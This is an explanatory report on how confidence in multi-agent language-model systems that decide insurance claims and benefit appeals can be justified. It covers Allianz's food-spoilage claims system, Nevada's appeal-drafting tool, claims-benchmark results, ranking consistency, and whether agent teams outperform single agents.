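# Assurance for multi-agent language-model systems that decide claims, benefits and similar cases

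## How does a system of language-model agents decide a case, and what is assurance?

A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to read and write ordinary language. Insurers and public agencies have begun to use these models on individual cases, such as a claim for storm losses or an appeal over unemployment benefit. Some insurers and agencies split the work among several models, each with its own instructions and its own part of the file, which together produce a proposed or final decision. Such a group is a multi-agent decision system.

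Assurance is justified confidence that a system of language-model agents is fit for a stated use. Claimants and the staff who sign off on the system's output need that confidence because they usually cannot see how it reached its answer. What justifies the confidence depends on what the system does and how much it decides alone, so it helps to start with a real example. Allianz, one of the world's largest insurers, has described its first such system in enough detail to follow a claim from start to finish.

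### One claim, seven agents

Allianz launched Project Nemo in Australia in July 2025 to handle only home contents claims of up to 500 Australian dollars for food that spoils when a storm cuts the power. These claims are simple, but many arrive at once after bad weather, when claims staff are busy with damaged houses. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* gives this as the reason the claims could take four days or more.

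In the company's worked example, an imaginary customer in Adelaide called Laura loses power for 20 hours and claims 250 dollars online. A planner agent, the kind that splits a case into tasks and sends them to other agents, starts the workflow. A cyber agent monitors data security. The coverage agent checks that Laura's policy covers food spoilage in severe weather, and the weather agent checks that a weather event matches her claim. The fraud agent looks for signs of fraud. The payout agent works out the amount and reports it to the planner. The audit agent then reviews the process and summarises what all the agents decided for a claims professional, who decides whether to pay. The professional starts from an agent's summary, which affects how much the human review is worth.

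It is less clear how each agent works. Emerj's *Artificial Intelligence at Allianz*, a trade analysis, describes the weather agent as consulting meteorological databases and the fraud agent as searching for statistical anomalies. Allianz's own accounts of Nemo do not include those details or specify which of the seven agents run on a language model and which are ordinary software.

Allianz has not named the model behind Nemo either. In January 2026 it announced a partnership with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The announcement mentions the food-spoilage system among Allianz's existing work but doesn't connect it to Claude. Under the partnership, Allianz staff get Claude on the company's internal platform, and its developers use Anthropic's programming tool. The two companies are also building agents for multi-step work in areas such as motor and health insurance, from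 document intake to claims processing, and systems that log every decision, its rationale and the data behind it. The stakes are much higher than Nemo's, because a health claim can matter far more to a person than a claim for spoiled food.

### The published figures

All the performance figures for Nemo come from Allianz, and nearly all of them are about speed. Laura's claim reaches the final human review less than five minutes after she files it. The whole process used to take several days and now takes a day or a few hours. Allianz says processing and settlement time has fallen by 80%.

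The baseline differs between accounts. In November 2025 it was "four days or more". In March 2026, Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* gave it as around seven days, cut to less than one. Going from four days to one is a 75% reduction, and going from seven to one is about 86%, so 80% is plausible with either baseline. But nobody outside Allianz can recompute the figure, because the company has not said how many claims it covers. In April 2026, Allianz Australia (2026) was more cautious, saying that the group had "piloted" the system in Australia and that it "has the potential" to cut times by around 80%. The trade press report *AI trial provides blueprint for future, Allianz says* also called it a pilot. These accounts do not make clear whether the 80% was measured over all live claims or estimated from a trial.

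If the agents finish within five minutes and the customer still waits "hours", most of the wait comes after the agents have finished, presumably while the claim sits in a person's queue or the payment goes through. Allianz does not break the time down. A breakdown would help because reviewers may read the same summary quite differently depending on how long their queue is.

The larger omission from Allianz's accounts of Nemo is the system's error rate. The accounts also leave out how many claims it has handled, what share it recommended for payment, how often a claims professional overruled it, and whether anyone outside the company has tested it. Allianz describes management dashboards that compare the system's outputs with actual claim outcomes, so it presumably has at least some of these numbers.

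Allianz's own commercial insurance arm warned in a November 2026 report that once a company embeds AI in everyday processes, even a small error rate can quickly produce a significant number of critical issues (summarised in IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk*, 2026). Allianz describes Nemo processing "thousands of simple claims" during a catastrophe. If Nemo processed 5,000 and got 2% wrong, a hundred households would receive the wrong answer or depend on a busy reviewer to notice the error. The 2% is only an illustration, and no one outside Allianz can say whether it is too high or too low.

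### The vocabulary

In a system that decides cases, an agent is a language model with a task, instructions and tools, such as a search of weather records or access to the policy database. An agent differs from a chatbot here because another agent, a program or a person acts on its output.

Extraction turns the documents in a case file into structured facts so that rules can be applied to them. Allianz's pet insurance business in Germany is a clearer example than Nemo. The customer uploads a vet's invoice, character-recognition software reads the text from the image, and AI models check key fields, such as the invoice date and policy number, and compare them with the policy data. If extraction gets the date wrong, the decision can be wrong even if every later step works correctly.

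A deterministic check is ordinary program code that gives the same result every time for the same inputs. It suits questions such as whether 250 is less than 500, or whether the date of a power cut falls inside the policy period. A language model can usually answer such questions too, but its answer may change from one run to another or when the same facts are worded differently.

Escalation means sending a case from the automated path to a person. Its trigger determines which cases a person sees. In the German pet business, cases go to human experts when the system is uncertain. For Nemo, Allianz says that potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers. Neither trigger would escalate a claim that the system wrongly recommended for payment without indicating uncertainty.

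A consequential decision is one that changes a person's rights, income, coverage or access to an essential service. Laura's claim only just qualifies, while an unemployment appeal clearly does, because a wrong decision may leave a person unable to pay the rent.

A system can make a wrongful denial, which refuses a person what they are owed, or a wrongful approval, which grants what they are not owed. A single accuracy figure does not distinguish between these errors. If an insurer receives 1,000 claims and owes payment on 900 of them, a system that pays every claim is 90% accurate and wrongly denies nobody. A system that refuses all 100 invalid claims, along with 100 valid ones, is also 90% accurate, but it turns away one in nine of the people who were owed money. Errors should therefore be reported as two rates, with wrongful denials as a share of the people who were owed and wrongful approvals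 as a share of those who were not.

Insurers have a direct reason to count wrongful approvals, because they pay for them. Allianz expected "reduced overpaying" to be one of the benefits of its Insurance Copilot, an earlier assistant for staff who handle motor and property claims. The claimant bears the cost of a wrongful denial. Many people might not dispute a denial over 250 dollars, and if they don't, the insurer may never learn that it made a mistake.

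### How builders arrange the agents

The simplest arrangement is a chain. One agent reads the documents and writes down the facts, another applies the policy terms to those facts, and another calculates the amount. In the simplest version, only the first agent sees the original documents, so if it misreads a date, the later agents treat the wrong date as fact.

Nemo uses a planner with specialists. This gives the builder more freedom than a chain does, because the planner can send out several tasks at once, skip those a case does not need, or repeat a question when the answer is incomplete. Allianz does not say how much of this Nemo's planner does, and it may need to do very little for claims as uniform as those for spoiled food. The specialists also have narrower jobs, which makes each one easier to test alone. The weak point is the plan. If Laura's policy had lapsed the week before the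 storm and the planner never assigned a check of the dates, all six specialists could do their own tasks correctly and still send a bad claim forward.

In another arrangement, one agent (the proposer) drafts the decision, and another (the checker) looks for mistakes and either passes the draft on or sends it back. Nemo's audit agent comes where a checker would in the process, but it is described as reviewing the process and writing a summary. An outside assessor would want to know early whether it can reopen the coverage agent's finding or only report it, because a summary of the six findings would repeat any errors in them.

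Builders can also run several agents in parallel and let them vote. Each decides the whole case without seeing the others' answers, and the system takes the majority decision, or sends the case to a person when the vote is split. Voting helps more when the agents make different mistakes. Three copies of one model given the same blurred invoice may well agree on the wrong amount.

A builder can combine these arrangements. For example, a planner can send the hardest question to three voters, and a chain can end with a checker. The same seven agents in the same arrangement could advise a claims handler or replace one, depending on what the organisation lets happen after the payout agent finishes.

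### How much the system decides alone

Four degrees of delegation cover most of the ground.

| Degree | What the system does on its own | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Prepares a summary, a recommendation or a draft decision | Decide every case |
| Routing | Chooses which queue or which member of staff a case goes to | Decide every case, on the path the system chose |
| Approving only | Grants claims that meet set conditions | Decide all the rest, including every refusal |
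| Approving and denying | Grants and refuses | Step in when the system escalates or the claimant complains |

Nemo is a drafting system with some routing. In the 2025 account, Maria Janssen, chief transformation officer at Allianz Services, said: "By design, payout decisions are never automated." The March 2026 account focuses on the escalation of potential rejections to experienced handlers. The two accounts are consistent if a claims professional authorises every payment and a more experienced one handles every likely refusal. Someone who read only the later account, though, could easily mistake Nemo for an approving-only system, in which no one reviews a wrongful approval before the money is paid.

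The German pet insurance business has gone further. It processed 49.7% of its claims fully automatically in 2025, and it pays simple claims within a few hours. Allianz does not say whether any of the automated claims were refused, so the business could be at the "approving only" level or beyond it. Nothing in Allianz's description suggests that the system uses several agents, so the case is evidence about delegation more than about multi-agent systems.

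Letting the system only approve cases is appealing because the organisation that chose to automate bears most of the risk of an unreviewed mistake. But it has drawbacks for claimants. Those whose cases the system does not approve wait longer than everyone else, and the person who then reads the file knows that the system did not approve it.

### A public agency: unemployment appeals in Nevada

One documented example from public benefits is Nevada's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation, which pays unemployment benefit. A person who loses a decision can appeal to a referee, a state employee who holds a hearing, takes evidence and testimony from all sides, and issues a written decision within 30 days. The pandemic left the department with a large backlog of appeals. Its *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an entry for a technology award, describes staff shortages and strict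 legal standards as further pressures on timely decisions.

Nevada approved a contract with Google in August 2024 for a tool that drafts rulings on unemployment appeals. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, the tool reviews the hearing information and documents, checks the relevant state law and regulations, and produces a ruling, which takes effect only if the referee signs it. In March 2026 the department planned to start using it within weeks. *Wrong answers, faster*, a later opinion piece in The Nevada Independent by the consultant Bryan Driscoll, described it as already in use.

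Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* explained the design, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. The program searches a database of Nevada's unemployment law and earlier appeals, then passes the results to a general-purpose language model, which uses them to write its answer. Public descriptions cover a single tool and don't mention a team of agents. Nevada's case therefore shows how a public body delegates to a language model, but it applies to groups of agents only by analogy.

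Nevada's tool has the same degree of delegation as Nemo, drafting, but it writes the whole ruling, including the law and the reasons, while Nemo only drafts a recommendation on a small payment. If the referee signs a bad ruling, the courts may not correct it because, as *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024) points out, a Nevada district court cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's.

Unlike Allianz, the department has made some facts about accuracy public. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and sometimes failed to gather information from all the appeal documents, which is a failure of extraction. Christopher Sewell, the department's director, said that staff had fixed both problems, and that teaching the system to make accurate rulings "is taking a lot longer than we thought". The contract required 90% of the tool's decisions to be correct, as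 judged by state workers, and the state wanted to do a bit better.

The 90% threshold was written down before the tool went live, and Allianz has published nothing comparable. But 90% is low for this kind of decision. Driscoll puts the department's outstanding appeals in summer 2024 at more than 10,000. If exactly 90% of drafts were correct, a backlog of 10,000 would produce about 1,000 wrong drafts for referees to catch. The threshold also does not distinguish between people wrongly refused benefit and people wrongly granted it.

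CDO Magazine's *Nevada Uses AI to Slash Unemployment Claims Backlog* (2025) reported a far more favorable figure, 99.99% accuracy, for an unemployment tool at the same department. This may well be a different tool, since the magazine says it handles the repetitive parts of the claims process. If it is the same tool, the figure is very hard to reconcile with what the director said nine months later.

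The tool makes long appeals much quicker, but short ones can take longer than before. Officials said that it could produce a ruling in five minutes, compared with ten minutes to several hours without it. A department spokesperson said that human review can add 10 to 30 minutes, so an appeal that used to take ten minutes could now take 15 to 35.

Utah has delegated less. *Novatio Deploys AI-Powered Adjudication Assistant to Help Utah Modernize Unemployment Claims Processing* (2026), a March press release from the contractor Novatio Solutions, announced an assistant built on Google's Gemini model. It questions claimants and assembles case summaries, timelines and relevant legal points for the state's adjudicators. This assistant also drafts material, but it does not propose a ruling. The press release contains no accuracy figures. In it, Utah's representative was more restrained than the vendor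 and spoke of the tool's potential to reduce follow-up calls to claimants. Even a summary can bias a decision if it leaves out a fact that would have helped the claimant.

### What assurance means

Confidence in a system like Nemo applies only to a particular use. Even if Allianz could show that Nemo rarely errs on Australian food-spoilage claims under 500 dollars, that evidence would not carry over to travel delays, simple motor claims or property damage, all of which the company has said it is exploring. The agents are modular, so moving them to new kinds of claim is technically easy, but evidence that a coverage agent reads one short clause reliably does not show that it can interpret the exclusions in a motor policy. A description of the use should also state how much the system decides without a person, because an error rate that is tolerable when an attentive person reads each draft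 may be intolerable once the system can refuse claims by itself.

Judging whether a system is fit requires a standard set before the results come in. Nevada's 90% is a crude example. A better standard would set separate limits for wrongful denials and wrongful approvals, and might also cover how often the system gives the same answer to the same case.

The confidence must also rest on evidence that a sceptical outsider could examine. Allianz may have good private reasons for trusting Nemo, but until it shares them, a policyholder has only Allianz's word and some speed figures. Some organisations write out their whole argument for trusting a system and attach the evidence, which is called an assurance case.

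Assurance draws on three activities that people often confuse. Testing means running the system on cases whose right answers are known, or that experts can judge, and counting its mistakes. Auditing means that someone independent of the people who built and run the system checks whether its records, controls and test results are what the organisation claims. Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must explain a decision, correct it if it was wrong and bear the consequences.

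It is harder to establish who is accountable for a decision when one organisation builds the system (the developer) and another uses it to decide cases (the deployer). In Nevada, Google runs the tool, the department decides to use it and a referee signs the ruling. The state does not ask claimants for consent before putting their appeals through the tool.

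## How accurately do language models decide whole cases?

Allianz has published no error rate for Nemo, and Nevada has published a 90% target but no score against it. The most detailed public evidence on whole claims comes from *InsClaimBench* (2026), a benchmark (a fixed set of test cases with reference answers) that researchers at Fudan University and Nanjing University released in October. It scores language models on the individual rules in an insurance claim, the decision to pay and the amount. It tests single models, so its results apply to multi-agent systems only by analogy.

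### From a claim file to a payment

The benchmark contains 3,780 invented claims in motor, property and health insurance. Claims experts, helped by language models, wrote the rules from policy terms, the law and professional knowledge. Each rule is a statement that is true or false of a given claim, for example that the event fell within the insurance period. A claim has about 23 rules on average, which makes 86,656 rule judgments in all. The experts also wrote formulas that combine the rule answers into three broader findings: whether the contract and claimant are eligible, what happened and what caused the loss, and whether the policy covers or excludes the loss.

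One example in the paper is a medical claim. The treatment took place during the policy's waiting period, when cover does not normally apply, but it followed an accident, and the policy makes an exception for accidents. All three findings are favourable, so the claim is payable. The bill is 24,000 yuan, of which 2,000 is outside the cover and 10,000 has already been compensated elsewhere, leaving 12,000. The policy pays half of the first 10,000 yuan and all of the rest, for a total of 7,000 yuan.

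The test covered six models. For each rule, a model received the whole claim file and the text of that one rule. It then received separate requests for the three findings and the payout decision. These requests included the file but not the rule texts or the model's earlier answers. If the model decided to pay, it received another request for the amount.

| Model | Single rules correct (%) | Every rule in the case correct (%) | Payout decision correct (%) | Decision and amount correct (%) |
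|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 95.48 | 36.90 | 80.05 | 69.72 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 94.58 | 31.96 | 79.29 | 73.15 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 91.85 | 26.43 | 76.64 | 64.88 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.48 | 15.03 | 74.23 | 47.54 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 89.31 | 14.68 | 80.19 | 64.26 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 87.13 | 26.51 | 77.46 | 69.21 |

Even the model with the best payout score, 80.19%, decided about one claim in five wrongly. None of the six models came near Nevada's 90% on these claims, though an unemployment appeal is a different task.

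The models did worse when they also had to get the amount right, within one yuan or 0.01%, whichever is larger. Kimi-K2.6 fell from first place to fifth once amounts counted. Even these joint scores may overstate the models' accuracy, because a model that correctly refuses a claim automatically gets the amount (zero) right. InsLogicBench, an earlier 2026 benchmark by Liu and colleagues, would not show the drop in accuracy when amounts count. According to *InsClaimBench*, it tests whether models can use the facts of a claim and the policy clauses to reach a verdict, but not whether they can work out the payment.

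All six models did worst on medical claims, getting 65.05% to 73.51% of payout decisions right. Kimi-K2.6 decided 86.80% of motor claims correctly but only 69.91% of medical ones. An insurer planning to use one system for both would need to see the two figures separately.

The published scores don't separate wrongful denials from wrongful approvals. They also don't show what share of claims was payable, so it is unclear how much better 80% is than the score from paying every claim.

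### Why 95% of rules becomes 37% of cases

If a model gets each rule right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets all *n* rules in a claim right with probability *p*ⁿ. With *p* = 0.9548 and *n* = 22.9, that is about 35%. GPT-5.6-Sol got every rule right in 36.90% of cases, roughly what its accuracy per rule implies. By the same formula, a model would need to get about 99.5% of rules right to get 90% of cases entirely right.

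Claims involve from about 14 rules for critical illness to 28 for property. Calculating the prediction separately for each type of insurance and then averaging raises it to about 36% for GPT-5.6-Sol, which is closer still.

The formula predicts too few fully correct cases for some of the other models. It predicts that Kimi-K2.6, with a single-rule accuracy of 89.31%, will get about 7.5% of cases fully correct, or 9% after allowing for length, but the measured figure is 14.68%. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it predicts 4% to 6%, and the measured figure is 26.51%. When one of these models gets a rule wrong in a file, it tends to get others wrong in the same file, which leaves more files with no errors. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the lowest single-rule accuracy of the six models, so an insurer choosing by that measure would have ranked it last, but it got more cases entirely right than Kimi-K2.6 or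 either Qwen model.

Errors are also concentrated in particular rules. GPT-5.6-Sol got one property rule, on whether an expense falls under a contractual exclusion, wrong in 44% of property claims. Those 550 errors make up about one in seven of the model's rule errors across all types of insurance. A builder could remove many errors by improving how the system handles that rule, provided the reference answers for it are correct.

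### Right decisions with wrong rules underneath

GPT-5.6-Sol got 80.05% of payout decisions right, but it got every rule right in only 36.90% of cases. At least one rule answer was wrong in 60% of its correct decisions and in 84% of Kimi-K2.6's. Many of these errors do not affect the outcome. For example, if a claim fails because the policy had lapsed, a mistake about an exclusion does not change the refusal.

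In 1.98 to 5.05% of all cases, a model judged every rule correctly but still made the wrong payout decision. For GPT-5.6-Sol, this happened in one in seven of the cases in which it judged every rule correctly. The reference decision follows mechanically from the rule answers, so an ordinary program that applied the experts' formula would have decided all of these cases correctly.

Of the three broader findings, every model was least accurate on what happened and what caused the loss, with accuracy between 70.21% and 75.58%. *InsClaimBench* stresses that these frequent errors are generally less likely to accompany a wrong payout decision than errors about eligibility or coverage. GPT-5.6-Sol's decision was wrong in 42% of cases with a causation error, compared with 63% for eligibility errors and 59% for coverage errors. But the model made so many causation errors that they accompanied 425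 of its 754 wrong decisions, more than the other two kinds did. A builder with limited time should probably still start with causation errors.

### Changing one fact

A model can score well on a set of claims without responding to the facts that should decide them. The benchmark tests for this using counterfactual pairs, which are two claim files with the same rules that differ only in selected facts. Its 3,780 claims form 375 families, each with one base claim and an average of nine variants. Every variant reverses the correct answer to a chosen rule. In the medical example, changing the cause of the treatment from an accident to an illness would remove the exception to the waiting period, and the correct payment would fall from 7,000 yuan to nothing.

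When a change to the claim changed the correct answer to a rule, the models judged both versions correctly 69 to 84% of the time. For the three broader findings, the figure was 51 to 69%. When a model got one of these findings right on the base claim, it still got it wrong on the changed version in 28.57 to 39.98% of cases. The models also changed between 6 and 16% of the findings that should have stayed the same. The paper reports no repeat runs on identical files, so some of these changes may be random variation.

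Models also got the new payment wrong in 8.69 to 18.89% of the pairs where they had judged all the changed rules correctly and had the base payment right. This counts both payments that should have changed and payments that should have stayed the same.

A model can also get the payment right despite wrong findings. The researchers examined pairs in which a finding should have changed, the correct amount stayed the same and the model got both amounts right. Depending on the model, 27.41 to 68.03% of these pairs contained an error about a finding that should have changed. Only 111 to 147 pairs per model qualified, so these rates are rough. Under the formula in the worked example, a claim pays only when all three findings are favourable, so in nearly all such pairs both claims must be refused, but on different grounds. The errors are then correct refusals in which the model is mistaken about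 the grounds. A claimant told that the policy excludes their loss, when the real obstacle is an unmet eligibility condition, may spend weeks gathering evidence on the wrong point.

The models gave their findings and payout decisions in separate requests, so a wrong finding was not necessarily the reason for the decision. No wrong answer about a rule or a finding was passed to the next step, so the paper's description of failures that "propagate" along a chain could mislead. In a system like Nemo, the payout agent may receive the coverage agent's conclusion, and the benchmark cannot show whether that would help or mislead it.

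### How the claims experts did

Four claims experts, working in two pairs, judged a sample of about 10% of the families without seeing the reference answers. They got 96.79% of payout decisions and 96.32% of amounts right, far more than any model. But on single rules, their accuracy of 93.99% was slightly below that of GPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini-3.8-Flash. The gap between experts and models was widest in determining what happened and what caused the loss, where the experts were most accurate, at 97.61%, and every model was least accurate.

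Part of the experts' advantage may come from the set-up, because they had the rules and the calculation rules, while the models made their payout decisions without the rule texts. An insurer would presumably give its system the rules, so the 74 to 80% range may understate what these models could do in a well-built system. Finding out by how much would take another experiment.

Two of the experts' figures are hard to reconcile. They judged 93.99% of rules correctly and got every rule right in 92.46% of cases. If their errors were independent, only about 24% of cases would be fully correct. If both figures are right, the experts must have misjudged roughly four in five rules in the other 7.54% of cases. Perhaps an expert misread a few files from the start, or perhaps the researchers calculated the case figure differently for people and for models. The paper doesn't explain this, so it would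 be unwise to treat the gap between 92.46% for the experts and 36.90% for the best model as the human advantage.

The experts in each pair also disagreed on about one rule judgment in twelve, so a difference of one or two percentage points between a model and an expert on individual rules means little.

### How far to trust the scores

*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) gives good reason to check any benchmark of this kind. It audits nine public tests in which models apply written policies to cases, though not *InsClaimBench*. In one tax test, the scoring program deleted decimal points, so it read an answer of 259,487.13 dollars as almost 26 million and marked it wrong. Rescoring the same answers with a corrected program raised the share accepted by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models. In another tax test, the program that produced the reference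 answers left out an instruction to replace negative amounts with zero, and restoring it changed 27 of 300 reference answers.

Benchmark scores can also be too high. Xiao and Cai found a budget task that gave full credit to replies that stated the right total but left out, or even reversed, the required judgment on whether the budget was sufficient. They also found a reference program that counted a dependent twice and forgot the taxpayer, two mistakes that cancelled out to give the right total exemption.

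The expert review gives *InsClaimBench* some protection against errors like these, since the experts agreed with nearly all of its payout decisions. But the rule that GPT-5.6-Sol got wrong in 44% of property claims was also the one that two of the other models got wrong most often. The rule may be hard, or its reference answers may be flawed. The researchers have kept the full set of rules and formulas private, so it is difficult for an outsider to tell which.

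GPT-5.6-Sol also wrote the claim files it was tested on, which may have given it an unfair advantage. To check, the researchers had a DeepSeek model generate a second set of files. Payout accuracy differed between the two sets by at most 1.09 percentage points across 24 comparisons, and none of the differences was statistically significant. This is reassuring about the payout decisions, but the comparison did not cover individual rules or amounts.

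The files are a bigger limitation. They are all text, and the generator supplied evidence to settle each rule. Real claims arrive with blurred invoices, missing pages and contradictory statements, so a system that has to extract the facts itself has more ways to fail. Stronger models may well score higher than the six tested, none of which was among the strongest available in autumn 2026 or came from Anthropic, which is working with Allianz. But the benchmark gives no basis for estimating how much higher, or whether the gap between single rules and whole cases would close.

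### The same people, ranked twice

Applicants have an interest in getting the same answer whichever day their case is decided. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of consistency with real assessments of 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people seeking homelessness services in St. Louis. Agencies there rank applicants by vulnerability because housing is scarce. To keep the data confidential, the researchers used two small models that they could run on their own computers. Each model compared about 40% of the possible pairs of households, and an algorithm turned the results into a ranked list.

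The researchers ran the whole procedure twice for each model. The correlation between the two lists ranged from 0.03 to 0.48, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Someone near the top of the queue in one run could easily be near the bottom in the next. The lists also bore little relation to the official vulnerability scores, with correlations between about −0.20 and 0.22. The official scores are disputed, and critics accuse them of bias against some groups, so disagreement with them doesn't prove the models wrong, but the inconsistency between runs is much harder to excuse.

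But the procedure may have caused some of the instability. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, showed that two runs agree more when each includes more comparisons, even if the individual judgments are no better. They therefore also counted contradictions within a single run, where a model puts household A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. Adding more people made the lists more stable but left the rate of contradictions about the same.

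That follow-up also covered emergency-room patients. In it, the small model Qwen2.5-7B produced the most stable lists on all four datasets, but also the most contradictions on three of them. A deployer that checked only whether the output stayed the same would have missed the contradictions.

Larger models did better on a simpler task in the 2025 study. Eight models, including GPT-4, chose between the same ten pairs of households ten times each, and their answers mostly stayed the same from one run to the next. All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and ranking hundreds of people differs from deciding one claim. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how repeatable a current claims system would be, but any deployer could afford to test its own system by running the same files twice.

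### Tests on real files

No public study appears to score a 2026 model on whole, real insurance claims or benefit cases with known correct answers. *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (2026) comes closest on claims. Mo, Quan and colleagues trained models on millions of past warranty claims to read a description of the problem and recommend a corrective action. An adjuster still handles the claim, so the study covers one early step.

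*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) used case files from a large Canadian child welfare agency. Language models could help trace themes through a family's case, but they could not correctly identify which of the caseworkers' notes were relevant to the family's goals, especially in complex cases. Invented files tend to remove this difficulty because, unlike real files, they come with the relevant evidence already matched to each rule.

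Vals AI, a model-testing company, tested language models on questions about SNAP, the main US food-assistance programme. In an archived version of the results, pass rates were about 57 to 61% for questions on preparing an application, applying and renewing benefits. The company concluded that the models were not accurate enough to be trusted at any stage of the process. The test used questions about the programme rather than case files, and some stages had fewer than 40 questions, but a system that often gets the programme's rules wrong is unlikely to apply them well.

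Real files also make it hard to define the right answer. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025), which uses the results of external appeals, in which an outside reviewer assesses a health insurer's denial, warns that the likely result of an appeal may not be the right one, and that models that predict past outcomes reproduce past bias. An insurer that tests a system on its own closed claims faces the same problem. If its staff wrongly refused one type of claim for years and few customers disputed the refusals, a model that makes the same mistake will score as accurate.

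## What changes when several agents share one decision?

All the accuracy figures so far come from single models. Dividing a claim among several agents could catch some of a single model's mistakes, but it can also introduce new ones, such as a fact getting lost between agents.

### The case for dividing the work

An agent that only decides whether a storm cut the power at an address needs a short instruction and one or two data sources. Its builder can run it on 500 past dates and addresses, count the errors and, if there are too many, replace the model without changing the rest of the system.

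Dividing the work among agents also lets a deployer limit what each agent can see and do. For example, a weather agent does not need a claimant's bank details, nor a fraud agent the power to release money. With these limits, a fault in either agent puts less of the file at risk.

The other reason to use several agents is to get a second look, either from a checker or from agents that each read a different part of a long file. A single model may overlook a line on page 140 of a medical record that an agent with only 20 pages to read would find. Tran and Kiela (2026) predict in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* that teams of agents become competitive when a single model makes poor use of a long or noisy input.

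An argument from information theory favours a single agent that reads the whole file. Let Y be the correct decision, C the full file and M the messages that the agents write about it. If the agents produce M from C alone, M cannot contain more information about Y than C does (I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)). A perfect reader of the file would therefore do at least as well as a perfect reader of the messages. Real models are imperfect readers, so the inequality doesn't show which arrangement is better for actual claims.

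Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) proves in *PACE* that when every agent has the same evidence, discussion among them adds no information about the answer. Discussion may still help because the agents do more computing, but then the fair comparison is with a single agent that does the same amount of computing.

Dividing a decision among agents also creates risks. A coverage agent that sees only a summary of the hospital's letter cannot notice when the summary contradicts the letter. Testing each agent separately can also miss problems because, as *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out, accidents can arise from interactions even when every component works as designed.

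### What controlled comparisons found

In the largest comparison, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, giving single agents and teams the same prompts, tools and computing budget. On financial analysis, the average success rate rose from 34.9% for a single agent to 63.1% for a team with a coordinator, a relative gain of 80.8%. On a planning task set in the game Minecraft, the rate fell from 56.8% for a single agent to 17.0% when agents worked separately and the system simply joined their outputs. Across all tasks and arrangements, using a team instead of a single agent changed performance by a relative average of −0.3%.

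The financial questions had parts that agents could research at the same time, such as company filings and regulatory news. In the planning task, each step depended on the one before, so the team spent its budget on messages about work that one agent could do in three moves. An insurance claim includes both kinds of work. Agents can check the weather and the policy dates separately, but the amount depends on what the policy covers.

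The researchers also estimated that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. This estimate is shaky because the statistical effect behind it weakened once they allowed for the similarity of results from the same benchmark, and they report the effect as directional rather than confirmed. If it holds, an insurer should expect no gain from a team, since the models in *InsClaimBench* already got 74 to 80% of payout decisions right.

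The same paper's error "amplification" factors, 17.2 for separate agents and 4.4 for teams with a coordinator, estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused during a run, not the increase in failed tasks. According to the paper, the share of tasks that ended in failure grew by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. Average success was 46.6% for single agents, 46.3% for teams with a coordinator and 37.0% for separate agents.

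Teams have mostly done worse in newer tests. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) tested the 45% rule on customer service for airlines, shops and telecoms companies, which is closer to claims handling than Minecraft is. The rule predicted that teams would do better than single agents in three combinations of model and industry. Even with no limit on computing, the differences were +0.7, −10.0 and +1.3 percentage points. GPT-5-mini did worse as a team in all three industries, by 11 to 28 points, and most of that loss came from runs in which the team used up its budget. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen* (2026), a team with two to three times the computing of a single agent only tied with it, at 73.9%.

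Tran and Kiela compared five team designs with a single agent on questions that require several linked facts. When the teams and the single agent had equal reasoning budgets, the single agent was best or statistically tied for best at every budget except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning.

Much of the apparent benefit of teams comes from comparing them with a single run of a model. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single run. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the team was compared with several independent runs combined, usually by a vote. In one of the studies, a single run averaged 67.0% and five agents that debated reached 71.5%, but a plain vote among the five agents' first answers reached 74.7%.

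Debate can lower accuracy because agents can persuade each other to abandon right answers as well as wrong ones. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent has a 30% chance of switching to the right answer, and a right agent has a 10% chance of switching to the wrong one. If 80% of the agents start out right, the round corrects 6% of all agents (0.20 × 0.30) and misleads 8% (0.80 × 0.10). In this model, accuracy falls whenever it starts above 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10), or 75%, and the higher it starts, the more it falls.

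*The More the Better?* (2026) probably describes the test closest to claims work. Models reviewed financial memos and flagged defects, and the study used the measured error rates to calculate what share of flags would be correct if only 2% of the items checked were defective.

| Set-up | Haiku 5.5: true flags (%) | Sonnet 5.5: true flags (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 56 | 100 |
| Team | 42 | 60 |
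| Scoped team | 57 | 88 |
| Majority of three runs | 87 | 100 |

If a fraud-detection team behaved like the Sonnet 5.5 team, two in five of its flags would be against honest claimants, while the same model working alone would raise almost no false flags. For Haiku 5.5, a vote among three runs helped far more than a team did. These figures cover false alarms but not missed defects, so the comparison is incomplete.

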